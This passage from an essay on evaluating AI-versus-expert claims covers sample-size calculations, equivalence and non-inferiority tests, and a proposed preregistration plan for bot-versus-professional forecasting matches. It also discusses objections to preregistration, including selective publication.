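where σ is the standard deviation of the score difference on a single question and δ is the true gap. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power.

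Metaculus's spring result gives a value for σ. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so it extended 3.62 points either side of the bots' average score of −1.25. Dividing by 1.98, the multiplier for 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives a σ of about 18.2. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would therefore take

7.85 × 18.2² / 1.25² ≈ 1,650 questions.

At 99 questions a match and three matches a year, this would take more than five years. The spring match had only about a 10% chance of detecting a gap that small.

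The required number is very sensitive to σ, which was about 42 in the second quarter of 2025:

| True gap (points per question) | Questions needed, σ = 18 | Questions needed, σ = 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 550 |
| 2.5 | 410 | 2,200 |
| 1.25 | 1,650 | 8,800 |

Planners should set δ to the smallest gap that would matter to someone choosing between the AI and the experts. They shouldn't use the gap from the last match, because that gap is mostly noise.

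A pilot is the best source for σ. *Progressive Disclosure* found a standard deviation of 1.19 on its quality scale in a pilot, and its smallest difference of interest was 0.5. Comparing two separate groups requires twice the formula's number in each group, which here is about 90 observations. The study collected 240 per group, which left room for error.

Guessing the expected results when planning a trial is riskier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models helped 153 beginners with laboratory work. The researchers expected 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to finish the main series of tasks, but far fewer did in either group. The trial found no significant effect on that registered outcome, and had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on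 several other measures, including partial progress. Because the main outcome was registered, the researchers couldn't present one of those as the main result without readers being able to tell.

### Testing whether two sides are equal

An equivalence test can show that AI performs about as well as experts, which a nonsignificant difference doesn't. Researchers start by assuming that the two differ by at least a given margin, then check whether the data rule that out.

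The usual test for equivalence consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the AI is worse than the experts by the margin or more, and the other whether it is better by the margin or more. If both possibilities are rejected, the AI and the experts are equivalent to within the margin. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

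For the spring match, the 90% interval is −1.25 ± 1.66 × 1.82, or −4.3 to 1.8. It lies within ±5 but extends below −3, so the data support parity within five points but not within three. The bots would trail by five points if they gave about 66.6% to outcomes that the professionals put at 70%, and by three points if they gave 67.9%.

The summer match had a smaller gap (−0.26) but is weaker evidence of parity. Its 90% interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, so that match alone doesn't establish parity even within five points. Combining the two matches gives an interval from −3.6 to 1.6, which supports parity within four points but not within three.

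The margin has to be chosen before the results are known. Anyone who has seen that the spring interval ends at −4.3 can choose a margin of five points and be certain of success. The five-point margin used here was chosen after seeing that interval, so the calculation illustrates the method but doesn't confirm parity.

Medical researchers often need only half of this test. In a non-inferiority test, they check whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin, and it can be better by any amount. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, describes a study called PANORAMA that compared an AI with 68 radiologists from 12 countries at finding pancreatic cancer on scans. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AI scored 0.92 and the pool of radiologists 0.88, which met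 criteria for both non-inferiority and superiority that the researchers had set in advance. Registering the criteria prevents researchers from choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results, but it doesn't ensure that they summarize the radiologists' performance fairly. For example, if they pooled the raw ratings of radiologists who used the scale differently, the pool would score lower than a typical member.

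### A model preregistration

The plan below is for a claim that AI forecasts world events as well as professionals do. It uses the format of Metaculus's matches, but with more questions. The last column shows which parts follow published guidance or practice and which are new suggestions, marked "proposal".

| Item | Text of the plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A team of ten AI bots forecasts as accurately as a team of ten professionals, to within five points per question. | Stating the hypothesis: van Miltenburg and colleagues. Margin: proposal |
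| System versions | A week before the first question, each bot's owner deposits its code, prompts and exact model versions, and changes nothing afterwards. If a company withdraws a model, that bot drops out and nobody replaces it. | Exact versions: *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Freeze and dropout rule: proposal |
| Attempt budget | Each bot submits one forecast per question and spends at most $20 on producing it. | Reporting limits: *STREAM (ChemBio)*. These limits: proposal |
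| Choice of bots | The ten bots with the highest total scores in the previous season. | Top ten on separate questions: Metaculus. Earlier season: proposal |
| Experts | Before writing the questions, the organizers recruit 30 professionals by past accuracy and divide them at random into three teams of ten. Each team answers 100 questions, with three days for each, and may use any tool except the competing bots. | Reporting recruitment, time and tools: *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Three teams: proposal |
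| Shared questions | 300 questions, no two of which depend on the same event. Both sides have the same deadline. Someone who can't see the forecasts decides whether to cancel a faulty question. | Defining test data first: Hofman and colleagues. Other rules: proposal |
| Missing answers | The team's forecast uses the members who answered. If nobody did, the team's forecast spreads the probability evenly. | First rule: Metaculus. Second: proposal |
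| Aggregation | On both sides, the median for yes-or-no questions, the median rescaled to total 100% for multiple choice, and the average distribution for numeric questions. Nobody recalibrates either team's forecasts. | Metaculus. Ban on recalibration: proposal |
| Main measure | The average head-to-head score on all the questions. Brier scores and results by question type are secondary. | Naming the measure: Hofman and colleagues. This measure: Metaculus |
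| Stopping rule | The organizers calculate the scores once, after the last question's scheduled end date. | Fixed sample size: van Miltenburg and colleagues. Ban on early scores: proposal |
| Changes and publication | The plan is public from the first day. The organizers publish the result within 60 days, whatever it is. If they change the analysis, they also give the result under the original plan. | Reporting changes: van Miltenburg and colleagues. Other rules: proposal |

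The human-baseline checklist by Wei and colleagues covers the experts in more detail.

If σ is 18 and the true gap is 1.25, this plan would have about a 97% chance of showing parity within five points. If σ is 26, the chance would still be 80%. The summer interval suggests that σ could be about 32 if that match had roughly 100 questions, which would lower the chance to about 61%. The organizers could guard against this by asking more questions, but paying the professionals is the main cost.

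The plan also fixes what the organizers may say afterwards, which is a proposal too. It extends the idea in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers should say in advance which results would change their conclusion:

| Result (bots minus professionals) | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval is entirely above zero | "The bot team forecast these questions more accurately than the professionals." |
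| The 95% interval is entirely below zero | "The professionals forecast these questions more accurately than the bot team." |
| The 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval is inside ±5 | "The two teams were equally accurate to within five points." |
| Anything else | "The test did not settle which team was more accurate." |

In the first two cases, the announcement must also give the size of the lead and its interval. No result would justify the claim "AI beats the best human forecasters", because the plan is to test teams of professionals, without trying to find the best people. Under these rules, the third wording would have applied to the spring 2026 match and the fourth to the summer match, even though the summer score was closer to zero.

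### Do models change too fast?

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the case for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One objects that experiments on language technology are quick to run, so researchers gain less by waiting for feedback on a plan than they would in a clinical trial. AI companies now release models so often that a system may be out of date before a study of it ends.

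Much of this objection concerns peer review of the plan, which Søgaard and colleagues assume throughout. A dated plan doesn't need peer review, and researchers can write one in a few days. Recruiting experts and waiting for questions to resolve takes months, with or without a plan.

A plan can also register a rule for choosing the system instead of naming one. Metaculus did this when it published its method during the first tournament, and it has since been able to compare very different generations of bots. A plan can also limit how much may change during the test. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered a plan that named the hardware and driver, allowed one change before the main run and required the study to stop after any later change. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) capped the number of changes to its system, kept every failed attempt and ruled out reusing test data that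 had already been seen.

The drawback of freezing the bots is that the result describes last season's bots, and someone deciding whether to rely on AI next year may care more about newer ones. But a test of a newer system that wasn't preregistered would leave them unsure how much of its lead came from selection.

### Discoveries made by exploring

Researchers often find the most interesting results by accident. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who wrote that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. In their dialogue, Søgaard and colleagues cite a study that found where a multilingual model could and couldn't transfer knowledge between languages, a result nobody could have fully predicted. They worry that researchers will avoid such work if registered studies carry more prestige.

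Preregistration lets researchers explore their data as long as they say so, and they can then test a surprising result on new data. The bots' spring lead on numeric questions is a good candidate for such a test, since they had trailed by 23.2 points on those questions in the second quarter of 2025. If numeric scores vary about as much as scores on other questions, confirming a true lead of 3.47 points, the size of the spring lead, would take around 215 numeric questions. The spring match had 21, so a special numeric tournament would be much quicker than waiting for ten more matches.

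Sticking to a plan can also mean using a worse method. One student in Hofman and colleagues' trial had registered a way of filling in missing answers, came to prefer another, and kept the first because of the plan. In a full study, the student could have reported both results and labeled the unregistered one exploratory.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration is worth the trouble only where mistakes have serious consequences, as with legal or medical decision support. That seems right for most AI research, since a developer comparing two prompts doesn't need a registry. But an organization that wants to replace doctors or analysts based on a comparison needs to preregister it, because the people affected can't easily repeat the test.

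### Registering many studies and publishing one

The most serious objection is that a company could register many comparisons and publish only the one it won. If its AI is only as good as the experts and it runs 20 independent studies, each with a 5% risk of a false win, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one false win. That win would still have a genuine registration. Van Miltenburg and colleagues admit that nothing in the system prevents multiple registrations.

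Private registrations make it easier to hide unpublished studies. Registries let researchers keep a plan private until they are ready to publish, which protects their ideas from competitors. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* was under embargo until July 2027, though the team lifted the embargo on publication. A company that wants credit for its registration should make it public at once, so that outsiders can count the studies that never appeared. An independent organizer offers stronger protection, because it can publish the result without the company's consent.

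Even public registration won't stop companies from entering only the contests they expect to win. Søgaard and colleagues imagine a physician who looks at his patients, then registers only the hypothesis that seems to fit. The registration is worthless if he tests the hypothesis on those same patients. If he uses new patients, the result is sound, and his earlier look only helped him choose a promising hypothesis.

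If a company practices privately and then wins a contest with new questions, the win is evidence about that contest. But a collection of such wins would exaggerate how often AI beats experts in general, because companies can choose contests they expect to win. To estimate the overall rate, someone other than the companies has to choose which kinds of work to test.
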